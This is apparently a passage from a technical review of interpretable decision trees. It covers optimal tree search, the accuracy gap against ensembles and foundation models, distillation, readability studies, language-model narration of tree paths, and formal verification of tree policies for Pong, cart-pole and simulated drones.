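On a supervised task every case has a correct answer, so we can measure the accuracy lost by using a tree instead of the best available model. This comparison needs a single tree, but much of the praise for "tree-based models" is for ensembles, including random forests and boosted ensembles. A boosted ensemble adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) used boosted ensembles of 300 trees of depth 6, so each ensemble can have up to 19,200 leaves. Nobody can read such a model, so its accuracy doesn't show how accurate a readable tree would be.

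### Searching for the best tree of a given size

A single tree can fall short because no small tree fits the task, or because the algorithm missed the one that does. Optimal-tree methods remove the second cause. CART's pruning formula adds a price per leaf to the error rate, but CART applies it only to cut-back versions of one greedy tree. An optimal method minimizes the same sum over every tree up to a chosen depth $d$:

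$$\min_{\text{depth}(T)\,\le\, d}\ \bigl[R(T) + \lambda\,|T|\bigr].$$

Here $R(T)$ is the error rate, $|T|$ is the number of leaves and $\lambda$ is the penalty per leaf. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

The fastest exact methods use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining stored solutions to smaller ones. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, name two facts that make this possible. After a split, the best subtree on one side doesn't depend on the other side. And different paths can lead to the same group of cases: patients who smoke and are over 60 form one group whichever test comes first, so the algorithm solves that group once. If $L(D,d)$ is the lowest cost for a group $D$ with $d$ levels left, then

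$$L(D,d) = \min\Bigl\{\lambda + \frac{m(D)}{N},\ \ \min_f\bigl[L(D_f,\,d-1) + L(D_{\bar f},\,d-1)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The first option makes the group a leaf. Here $m(D)$ is the number of cases in the group without its majority label, and $N$ is the number of cases in the whole data set. The second option splits the group, trying every test $f$ and adding the lowest costs of the two resulting groups.

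Branch and bound avoids most of this work by discarding options that can't lead to a better tree. Suppose the algorithm minimizes the error rate plus a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, and a group holds 100 of 1,000 cases, 15 of them with the minority label. Making the group a leaf adds 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035 to the total. Any split creates at least two leaves, which add 0.04 even with no errors, so the algorithm need not try any. It also discards whole tests. If the best tree so far totals 0.20, the algorithm can skip a root test whose two sides must together total at least 0.22.

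The search still grows quickly with depth. With $k$ on/off inputs there can be about $(2k)^d$ groups to solve, or 320 billion for 100 inputs and a depth of 5. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) shortens the search by being thorough only near the root. Its SPLIT algorithm tries all combinations of tests for the first two levels of a five-level tree and assumes greedy splits below. Once it has chosen the top, it replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. This loses very little accuracy because a poor split affects only the cases that reach it, and few cases reach each split near the leaves. On a data set of bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an exact method.

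*Breiman meets Bellman* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) treats growing a tree as a Markov decision process. The state is a group of cases and its depth, and an action either splits the group or gives it a label. Errors and splits reduce the reward, so the best policy is the best tree. The paper's method, DPDT, keeps the problem small by running CART on each group and considering only the tests in the resulting tree. A test from lower in CART's tree can therefore become the root, which lets DPDT solve the XOR pattern that CART fails on at depth 2.

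### What the search gains

Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 two-class data sets. On new cases, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's trees with the same depth limit by 1.3 percentage points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. The main advantage of optimal trees is therefore that they are smaller for the same accuracy. The choice of depth limit also explains why earlier studies disagreed, since those that set no limit for CART tended to find no advantage for optimal trees.

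Even with more data, CART trees remain larger or less accurate than optimal trees. When van der Linden and colleagues generated cases from a random tree with up to eight leaves, both methods eventually predicted every new case correctly, but CART used 11 leaves on average and the optimal method used eight. With a depth limit, CART levelled off at 98% accuracy. On 10,000 cases of electricity market data, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than 100 leaves.

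Part of the difference comes from what each method optimizes. Suppose a node has 80 cases labelled Left and 20 labelled Right, and a split produces one half with 50 Left and another with 30 Left and 20 Right. Both halves still predict Left, so there are still 20 errors, and the split would not improve the score of a greedy method that counted errors. But Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.24 because one half now contains only Left cases. Greedy methods therefore need a measure like Gini impurity, while optimal methods can minimize errors directly. When van der Linden and colleagues made optimal methods minimize Gini impurity instead, accuracy on new cases fell significantly.

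Gains on the training data can be much larger and can mislead. On 16 data sets, Kohler and colleagues found that optimal trees of depth 3 fitted the training cases 5.0 percentage points better than CART on average, although the difference was below 2.5 points on half of them. DPDT came within 0.4 points of the optimum on average. The largest gap between CART and the optimal tree was on a set of image regions, where CART classified 57.4% of training cases correctly, DPDT 87.9% and the optimal tree 88.7%. That set has seven equally common classes and CART's score is about four sevenths, so CART presumably separated one class at a time and reached the depth limit after four.

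On eight small data sets with trees of depth 5, DPDT beat CART by an average of 5.3 points on training cases but only 0.7 points on new ones. These trees used default settings, and van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal methods overfit small data sets unless the user tunes tree size. It is realistic to expect a gap of a point or two on new cases, though Babbar and colleagues cite gaps of up to ten points on some data sets.

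### Single trees against the most accurate models

Even the best small tree usually trails an ensemble by more than it gains over CART. Matjašec, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025), in *RO-FIGS*, tested many kinds of model on 22 two-class data sets. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the data sets, optimal trees scored 70.7%, a neural network with two hidden layers 76.3%, and CatBoost, a boosted ensemble, 78.2%. The differences vary widely between data sets:

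| Data set | Greedy tree | Optimal tree | CatBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 63.3% | 64.1% | 60.3% | 55.8% |
| Credit approval | 83.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Breast tumours | 91.8% | 92.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Spam email | 90.4% | 87.9% | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| Speed dating | 63.8% | 60.1% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Biodegradable chemicals | 78.3% | 76.5% | 85.3% | 86.2% |
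| Tic-tac-toe positions | 92.2% | 67.6% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Monks-2 (a logic puzzle) | 94.6% | 52.8% | 78.3% | 99.9% |

A single tree loses no accuracy on the blood donor data, little on credit approval, and about four to eight points on most of the other datasets. The optimal trees often score below the greedy ones here, probably because they had a tighter size limit. They may also have been trained to minimize overall error, which gives little weight to a rare class. In Monks-2, the label is positive when exactly two of six attributes have their first value. A tree needs many leaves to express that rule, so the greedy tree that scores 94.6% is probably too large to read easily.

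The accuracy gap between single trees and the best models has since grown. A tabular foundation model is a large network pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes the labelled cases of a new table as part of its input and predicts the labels of the rest without further training. In a comparison of 153 data sets by Tanna and colleagues, the best such model had an average AUC of 0.908, compared with 0.876 for CatBoost and 0.872 for XGBoost, both boosted ensembles. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The ensembles used one fixed configuration, so tuning them might narrow their gap with the foundation model.

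Other tests also found foundation models more accurate than boosted ensembles. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the model TabPFN scored 0.854 on average over 49 data sets and XGBoost 0.828. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a paper by the model's developers, reports that a newer version beat XGBoost with default settings on every small or medium-sized classification data set tested, and on 87% of larger ones. A small tree is therefore less accurate than a boosted ensemble, which is now less accurate than the best foundation models. The two gaps can't be added up because they come from different data sets and measures.

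Models that people can at least partly read rank differently depending on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 data sets, with greedy trees limited to a depth of 6. When the task was to predict a number, trees were in the lowest of three groups, and they fell further behind when the test cases covered a range of values missing from the training data. They did worst where the relationship was close to linear, as the staircase argument from the previous section suggests. When the task was to choose between two classes, most methods performed about equally well. Optimal trees were slightly less accurate than greedy ones but much smaller, and took about 100 times as long to train.

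### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Part of her argument is that readable models are often just as accurate when the inputs are meaningful and well prepared. Someone who records a defendant's age and number of past arrests has already done the work that a network does when it extracts features from raw data. The remaining relationship is often simple, with a lot of unexplained variation, so many different models reach the same accuracy, and some of them are likely to be readable.

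Xin and colleagues counted a trillion nearly optimal trees for a data set on reoffending, which supports the last step, as do the blood donor and credit data above. Noise in the labels strengthens the case because it leaves less for a complicated model to learn. When van der Linden and colleagues flipped a large share of the labels in their artificial data, large greedy trees became less accurate than small ones. Billa and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and others as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

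However, that comparison concerned additive models, which usually give the best results among readable models. An additive model fits one curve per input and adds up their values, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.9080 for one such model, the explainable boosting machine, on 24 real data sets. The boosted ensemble LightGBM scored only slightly higher, at 0.9094. But the additive model had an average of 2,278 components, too many for anyone to work through by hand. It is still decomposable in Lipton's terms, since a person can inspect each curve. Rudin's argument can therefore hold for readable models in general even though a single small tree loses accuracy.

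Linear models are also readable, but they do less well. *TabArena* (2025) rates models by Elo, the chess rating system, treating each data set as a match. After tuning and averaging several versions of each, the best network is rated 1,569 and LightGBM 1,532. The best linear model is rated 919, so by the Elo formula it would beat LightGBM on about 3% of data sets.

The argument is harder to make for large data sets, because they contain enough cases to support fine distinctions. Van der Linden and colleagues found that greedy trees trained on records of forest cover and particle collisions, with more than half a million cases each, kept getting more accurate as they received more data. The trees also kept growing, on some data sets to tens of thousands of nodes, and a tree that stays small can't use the extra information.

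Rudin's claim about tables with meaningful inputs isn't meant to cover images, which many agents observe. One data set in *RO-FIGS* consists of scanned handwritten digits, where each input is the brightness of a pixel. Optimal trees scored 92.3% on it, while CatBoost and the neural network both scored 98.0%, so the trees' error rate was almost four times as high.

### Where trees and networks fit each other badly

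The tasks that cost a tree most are those where many inputs each carry a little information. Suppose 15 on/off inputs are independent and equally often on and off, and the correct answer is whichever value the majority has. One artificial neuron with 15 equal weights computes this exactly. A tree has to keep testing until eight inputs agree, and there are

$$2\binom{15}{7} = 12{,}870$$

ways for that to happen, each with its own leaf. A tree of depth 3 can test only three of the inputs on any path and is right about 66% of the time. A perfect search can't improve on this, because every input is equally informative. Pixels, word counts and noisy sensors often resemble this example more than they resemble a patient's age.

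*A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies the opposite problem, fitting a network to a tree. A network with one hidden layer typically adds up functions that are flat on one side of a line and slope on the other. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. To approximate this jump over a distance $w$, the network's output must rise with a slope of $1/w$. Its slope therefore changes by $1/w$ at the start of the rise and again at the end, a total of $2/w$, which grows without bound as $w$ shrinks.

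Kumar measures complexity by Radon total variation, which extends this sum of slope changes to many inputs and reflects how large the network's weights must be. This measure is infinite for an axis-aligned tree. With two or more inputs, it generally stays infinite even if a ramp or an S-shaped curve replaces each threshold. Smoothing the whole tree with a bell curve makes the measure finite, but Kumar's bound on it then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

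Yet a network of this kind can make exactly the same decisions as a tree. For a tree that outputs "yes" inside a box, Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches a fixed cutoff exactly at the box's edges, so every decision matches. Near the edges, the score changes gradually, while the tree's output jumps. A network and a tree can therefore assign the same label to every case but different probabilities to borderline ones, so high fidelity in labels is weak evidence that a tree's probabilities match its teacher's.

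These theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer and limited weights, and they don't show that deep networks have the same difficulty. They also don't set a limit on the accuracy a tree must lose. That loss depends on how well a tree can fit a network, and the tree has to grow to match slanted boundaries and majority votes.

### Learning from a teacher or from the labels

A strong teacher may reduce the accuracy a small tree loses. The teacher can label extra cases, which is how TREPAN beat trees fitted to the correct answers. It can also supply probabilities. Suppose ten loan applicants in the same leaf each have a 70% chance of defaulting. About 5% of the time, fewer than half of them will default, and the leaf will wrongly learn to predict no default. A good teacher labels each applicant with a probability near 0.7, so chance has less influence on the tree. *Rectified Decision Trees*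 (2019) trains trees on such "soft" labels and argues that they can beat ordinary ones.

The published comparisons mostly favour distillation. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) fitted trees of up to depth 10 to images of handwritten digits and to Connect Four positions. At every depth tested, trees that learned from a network were more accurate than trees that learned from the labels. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) enlarged a bank's data set by 25% with cases labelled by a network. The resulting trees had more uniform leaves than standard trees of the same depth, which is encouraging but does not necessarily mean that they predict better.

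The largest test used tree ensembles rather than single trees. When Tanna and colleagues trained XGBoost on the outputs of their best foundation model, the teacher, its average AUC rose from 0.872 to 0.882, still well below the teacher's 0.908. Compared with CatBoost trained on the labels, the distilled ensemble gained 0.011 on data sets with at most 21 inputs but only 0.001 on those with more. On a data set of internet advertisements with 1,558 inputs, the teacher scored 0.972, below CatBoost's 0.978, and the distilled ensemble did worse than both, at 0.950.

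The teacher must also label only cases whose labels it has not been given. A foundation model that is given a case's label repeats it with near certainty, so its probabilities add no information beyond the label. Tanna and colleagues therefore split the data into five parts and had the teacher label each part using only the other four. *Rectified Decision Trees* uses a similar procedure for ordinary teachers.

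So distillation is worth trying for a small tree when the teacher is clearly more accurate than a model fitted directly to the labels. The tree's size still limits its accuracy, however. In the majority-vote example, a tree of depth 3 would reach only 66% even with a perfect teacher.

### When one prediction affects the next

A difference in accuracy that hardly matters when a tree classifies separate cases can matter a great deal when it chooses an agent's actions. Suppose a better search raises a tree's accuracy from 98.0% to 99.3%, the same 1.3 points that optimal trees gained at depth 3. If the tree assesses separate loan applications, it makes 13 fewer errors per 1,000. If it chooses an agent's actions and errs at random, the average time to its first mistake rises from 50 steps to about 143. The return almost triples if every step earns a reward of 1 and one mistake ends the episode,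 but it may hardly change if the agent recovers easily.

When a tree is four to eight percentage points less accurate than a network, a bank might accept the loss to get a readable model. A controller with the same loss would make about one extra error in every 20 steps, and covariate shift would then raise its error rate further.

An optimal tree for imitating a teacher is also not an optimal policy, because the standard objective penalizes all errors equally. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that optimal methods can directly minimize other objectives, including ones that penalize some errors more than others. One could therefore penalize each wrong action by the return it loses according to the teacher's Q-values. VIPER weights each state by the return its worst action would lose, but dynamic programming could use the loss from the action the tree picks. The states would still have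 to come from running the tree, so every round of DAgger would have to repeat the search.

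## How large a tree people can read and software can verify

A tree can be worth some loss of reward or accuracy because people can read it if it is small, and software can prove facts about it even if it is far too large to read. The largest trees in the main reading experiment below had 11 leaves, while software has checked policies with thousands of nodes.

### Following a path and taking in a tree

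*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested which properties of a tree slow readers down. Sixty-nine students, university staff and researchers answered the first set of questions in a 98-question online survey, and 52 of them finished it. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, using familiar facts such as whether the animal has a backbone.

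Four kinds of question had right and wrong answers, and each has a counterpart for someone reading a policy:

| Task | Similar question about a policy | Mean time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | What will the agent do in this state? | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Find what would have to change for the animal to be in another class | What would make the agent act differently? | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
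| Check a statement against the tree | Does the agent always brake near an obstacle? | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover an unusual property within a class | Does the agent do anything odd? | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The depth of the deepest leaf people had to reach to find the answer slowed them down most. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased answering time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. The number of leaves had a weaker effect, because a reader who follows one path can ignore the rest of the tree.

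The order reversed when people rated whole trees. Across 11 trees, the average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with depth. This fits Lipton's distinction between following a single decision and grasping the whole model. Some decisions in a deep, narrow tree are slow to follow. A shallow tree with many leaves is easy to use but hard to understand as a whole.

The discovery task had the most wrong answers, and it is the closest to what researchers did when they noticed the opponent's paddle in the Pong tree. Data-mining experts got 89% right and students 64%, even though no tree in that task had more than 11 leaves. In the classification task, the students' error rate was only a few percentage points above the experts'. A novice may therefore be able to use a tree without trouble and still miss a fault in it.

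These results don't show how large a tree can get before people can no longer read it. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying them to large trees, and most tree policies are larger than any tree they tested. DTPO's limit of 16 leaves is close to the sizes they tested, but SYMPOL's control trees averaged about 50 nodes and VIPER's Atari Pong tree had 769. Policy inputs such as pole velocities and line loadings are also less familiar than the feathers and fins in the tested trees, so people would probably do worse on a policy of the same size.

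### The same tree in another form

How a tree is displayed can matter as much as its size. In side-by-side comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, the survey's respondents preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They preferred a diagram with coloured charts to plain text by 2.31, though probably in part because they had already spent most of the survey with that style of diagram. They preferred meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. Still, a policy printed as text with inputs named "x7" and "x12" is harder to read than one would expect from its leaf count.

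A tree diagram may not be the best format. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked business students with no experience of these formats to classify a case, check a statement and decide whether two models were equivalent. According to the summary in Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, the students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident.

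Any tree can be rewritten as a table with one row per leaf. The small cart-pole tree from the first section becomes:

| Pole angular velocity | Pole angle | Push |
|---|---|---|
| at most 0 | at most 0.02 | left |
| at most 0 | above 0.02 | right |
| above 0 | at most −0.02 | left |
| above 0 | above −0.02 | right |

Every state matches exactly one row of the table, and the symmetry between left and right is easier to see than in the diagram. A better format helps only when the policy is small, because with hundreds of leaves the table would be as unreadable as the tree.

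### Why counting leaves is not enough

Alex Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper that size alone is too simple a measure of a model's readability. Size doesn't measure what the tests mean to the reader, and an algorithm that minimizes it can produce a model too crude for experts to accept. Piltaver and colleagues also cite evidence that people find a model harder to understand when it conflicts with what they already know.

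Freitas also noted that the tree format can force repetition. For example, "brake if the road is wet and the car is fast, or if an obstacle is close and ahead" takes two lines when written as rules. A tree that starts with the wet road has to test for the obstacle on the branch where the road is dry, and again on the branch where the road is wet but the car is slow, which makes six tests and seven leaves. A reader has to notice that the two obstacle subtrees are identical, because the leaf count doesn't show the repetition.

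In the 2016 survey, the leaf count predicted people's ratings almost perfectly, which seems to contradict Freitas. Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that also accounts for how many animals end up in each leaf, and it correlated slightly less with the ratings, at 0.94. However, the survey couldn't test whether meaning matters more than size, because the rated trees all used the same animals, the same kind of names and the same display, and could differ in little except structure. Freitas's objection therefore still applies to policies whose inputs differ in familiarity.

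### Having a language model explain the path

If people struggle with thresholds and coded names, a language model could turn the path into ordinary sentences. Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HiBRIDGE* with a robot that takes part in group conversations. A neural network chooses whom the robot addresses and what kind of remark it makes, such as a question or an answer. They fitted decision trees to the network's choices, then gave the relevant paths to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to explain the choice in simple language.

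One study compared two versions of decision-tree explanations for a robot's choices. One version used a single tree for the whole choice. The other used a separate tree for each stage, such as whether to address one person or everyone, and then whether to start a topic or respond. Twenty people watched clips of the robot and read the explanations. When they saw both versions side by side, they chose the staged one 45 times and the single-tree one 23 times. They accepted both in seven cases and neither in five.

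Despite that preference, participants predicted the robot's next action about equally well with either explanation or with none. Their ratings of the two versions, collected separately, didn't differ significantly either. The sample was small, and several remarks were often reasonable at the same moment, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. No group read the bare paths, so the experiment also can't show whether the narration improved on them.

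In the published examples, narration translates tests that mean nothing to most people, such as "global_in_degree_2 = 1.163 > 1.065", into statements they can understand, such as "the right participant had been receiving more attention than usual". The survey's result on meaningful names suggests that this translation is useful.

But the same examples contain claims that the paths don't support. In one, the robot asks both participants a follow-up question. According to the narration, addressing both "made sure that attention stayed shared". The tree contains only tests and outputs, so the language model made up this motive. It also added that the robot had spoken to both participants earlier, although the test on the path checks only whether someone had addressed the whole group in that turn.

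A subtler error is in the reason the narration gives, that the robot had been the focus of much of the group's attention. That was true at the time, but the test only required the amount of speech directed at the robot to be no more than about 0.9 standard deviations below average. A robot that had received an average amount of attention would also pass, but someone who took the narration as a rule would expect it to behave differently.

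In another example, the narration mentions a conversation that had gone on for a while "without becoming repetitive", but none of the seven tests on that path measures repetition. The closest ones concern how long a single turn lasted.

The instructions also limited each narration to the two or so most relevant features, while the staged path in the first example contains 19 tests, so the language model selected which conditions to leave out. A program can choose more reliably by removing the conditions that weren't needed for the decision, as described in the section on importance. It could then fill a fixed sentence template with a readable name and the actual threshold for each remaining test. The text would be duller than GPT-5.4's, but every statement would be true of the tree.

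Even an accurate narration describes only the tree. If the tree and the network give different outputs for a remark, or the same output for different reasons, fluent sentences make the mismatch harder to notice. Narration is safer when the tree itself chooses the action.

### Checking a policy box by box

Software can check a tree one leaf at a time. Each test on the path to a leaf cuts off part of one input's range, so the states that reach that leaf form a box, and the policy takes the same action everywhere inside it.

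Suppose we want to know whether a small measurement error could change the action in the starting state from the first section, where the pole angle is 0.023 and the angular velocity is 0.015. The small cart-pole tree pushes right there and has two "push left" boxes. To reach the nearer box, the angular velocity has to fall by 0.015 and the angle by 0.003. To reach the other, the angle has to fall by 0.043. These two comparisons prove that the action stays the same in all of the infinitely many states that differ from the starting state by less than 0.015 in both angle and angular velocity.

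Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that such questions are generally easier to answer for trees than for networks. They considered models with on/off inputs and asked how the time needed grows with the size of the model:

| Question about one decision | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to alter the answer? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
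| Do these known inputs guarantee the answer? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown inputs give this answer? | polynomial time | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the other entries, no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP or a similar unexpected equality holds. The problem in the third row is believed to be harder for the network than for the tree. As noted earlier, dropping conditions one by one quickly gives a reason with no unnecessary conditions, but the third row shows that finding the shortest possible reason can be hard even when the model is a tree.

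The comparison is also relative to each model's own size. In the majority-vote example, one artificial neuron computes the same function as a tree with 12,870 leaves. A method that is fast relative to the tree's size gains nothing if the tree has to be exponentially larger than the network it replaces.

Proving something about a whole episode is harder than checking one decision because each action changes the next state, so the software needs the rules of the environment as well as the policy. If those rules are linear within each region, the claim "some state leads to a crash within 40 steps" can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". A solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula. If it proves that none exist, no state leads to a crash within 40 steps.

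A tree with 16 leaves allows $16^{40}$, or about $10^{48}$, sequences of leaves over 40 steps. Solvers rule out huge groups of these sequences at once, but the number of steps and the complexity of the environment can matter more for verification than the number of nodes.

### What VIPER proved for Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues proved different things for different VIPER trees:

| Policy | Nodes | Result | Time |
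|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | how much five particular states can change before the action does | under 3 s per state |
| Toy Pong | 31 | after a repair, the ball never gets past the paddle | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 | the pole stays up for the first 10 steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole with formulas in the leaves | 3 | the pole returns to upright from a small region around it | 3.9 s |

The largest tree has the weakest verification result because Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical description of Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove anything about winning or losing. They could only measure how much each of five states could change before the tree chose a different action. This check took 36 to 40 seconds per state on the DAgger tree, which is about ten times as large, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes.

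They ran the same check on a neural policy with Reluplex, a 2017 tool for verifying neural networks. It took 12 to 649 seconds for each of four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

Toy Pong gives the strongest result, because its rules are simple enough to write down. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves down, it is moving up again within 40 steps. If this holds, the same argument applies after every bounce, so the policy never loses.

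The first attempt at a proof failed because the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The tree had earned a perfect score in 50 test games, so testing hadn't revealed the fault. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of the tree that gives a safer action in that region, and the proof then succeeded. It also succeeded when they kept the original tree and made the paddle slightly longer, although that changes the game rather than the policy.

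The cart-pole proofs run quickly but are limited in scope. The first covers ten steps of a 200-step task, assumes every input starts within 0.05 of zero and replaces the true motion with a linear approximation. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright rather than just staying above a limit. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, although the tree earned the maximum return.

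They got a stable tree by replacing the teacher with a classical controller designed for stability and putting linear formulas in the leaves. The stability proof covers starting states within 0.03 of the target on every input and uses a close polynomial approximation of the motion.

### Thousands of nodes per drone

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes a much larger application, in which networks control teams of simulated drones. The drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other one of 128 possible messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal trained the networks, recorded 100,000 decisions and used CART to fit a tree for each drone.

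At a depth of 15, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes and matched its network in 97.9% of recorded states. At a depth of 20, each tree had about 4,200 internal nodes and matched in 98.3%, but the process was 71% slower. This fidelity depended on inputs that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, fidelity was 78.2%.

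The trees have too many tests to read, 1,800 per drone, so Farooq and Iqbal summarize the trees by counting splits. The distance to the nearest target accounts for 18% of the splits, the number of drones within communication range for 12% and the distance to the edge of the grid for 9%. Split counts are a crude measure of importance even for a tree, and the drones' networks aren't given the distance to the nearest target directly, so the 18% describes the trees only roughly and is weak evidence about what the networks use.

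For closer auditing, they extract the parts of a tree that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes, which is within the range that Piltaver and colleagues tested. Software can thus check all of a large tree while people read only the parts that matter for a particular risk.

The software here is PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Farooq and Iqbal specified 18 properties and found that the five-drone team met 16, including all five on safety:

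| Property | Required | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| A drone leaves the grid | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% |
| The team gets stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| All drones stay in contact | at least 90% | 94.3% |
| The team reaches all targets in time | at least 50% | 43.8% (not met) |
| Drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% (not met) |

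Checking five drones took 52 minutes and checking seven took almost four hours. The full system has too many states to check at once, so PRISM examined two drones at a time and added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs. The sum can't be lower than the probability that at least one pair collides, so this step is sound.

The weak point is how the model represents the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal estimated the drones' behaviour from 1,000 simulated runs, so the collision probability for each pair is also an estimate, with a possible error of 0.08 percentage points. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points. That exceeds the 1% limit even before adding the calculated 0.41%, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total remains well below the limit.

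The errors are unlikely to be that large in every pair and all in the same direction, and simulations gave a similar collision rate of 0.38%. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim guaranteed upper limits. The result is a careful estimate for the trees, not a proof like the toy Pong result.

### A proof about the student leaves out the teacher

Suppose the proof for the trees were airtight. It would still not show that the networks are safe, because the 2.1% of states where a tree and its network disagree might include the ones that lead to collisions. Farooq and Iqbal give a worst-case bound. If the tree has a probability $\hat p$ of a bad event, disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of states and acts for $H$ steps, then the network's probability satisfies

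$$p \le \hat p + H\varepsilon.$$

With 200 steps and a disagreement of 2.1%, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a collision rate below 1% when the tree's rate is 0.3% would require the two policies to disagree in at most about one state in 29,000.

In toy Pong, the solver found a case where the tree missed the ball but the network handled it correctly. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree and proved that it never loses, but the proof does not cover the network. They add that they couldn't know whether the network had faults elsewhere.

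Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks directly for 10,000 episodes. Drones collided in 0.2% of them, compared with 0.3% for the trees, and networks and trees differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on the other two safety properties they compared. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps explain the close match.

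This is good evidence that the networks are about as safe as the trees under the tested conditions. But it comes from the simulation, which doesn't require fitting a tree. The simulation also covers only drones that start at random positions. A cluster of drones taking off together might behave differently, and the trees' results don't cover that case either.

In a small enough environment, software can check the network directly, without a tree. The model checker that Gross and colleagues used on their taxi policies does this by computing the network's action in every state the policy can reach. Farooq and Iqbal note that such tools have been limited to single agents, which is why they used trees.

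The simplest way to make a proof about the trees apply to the drones is to control the drones with the trees instead of the networks. The networks reached all three targets in 48.2% of simulated episodes, compared with the 43.8% that PRISM calculated for the trees, so the switch would mean roughly one fewer completed mission in every 23 attempted.
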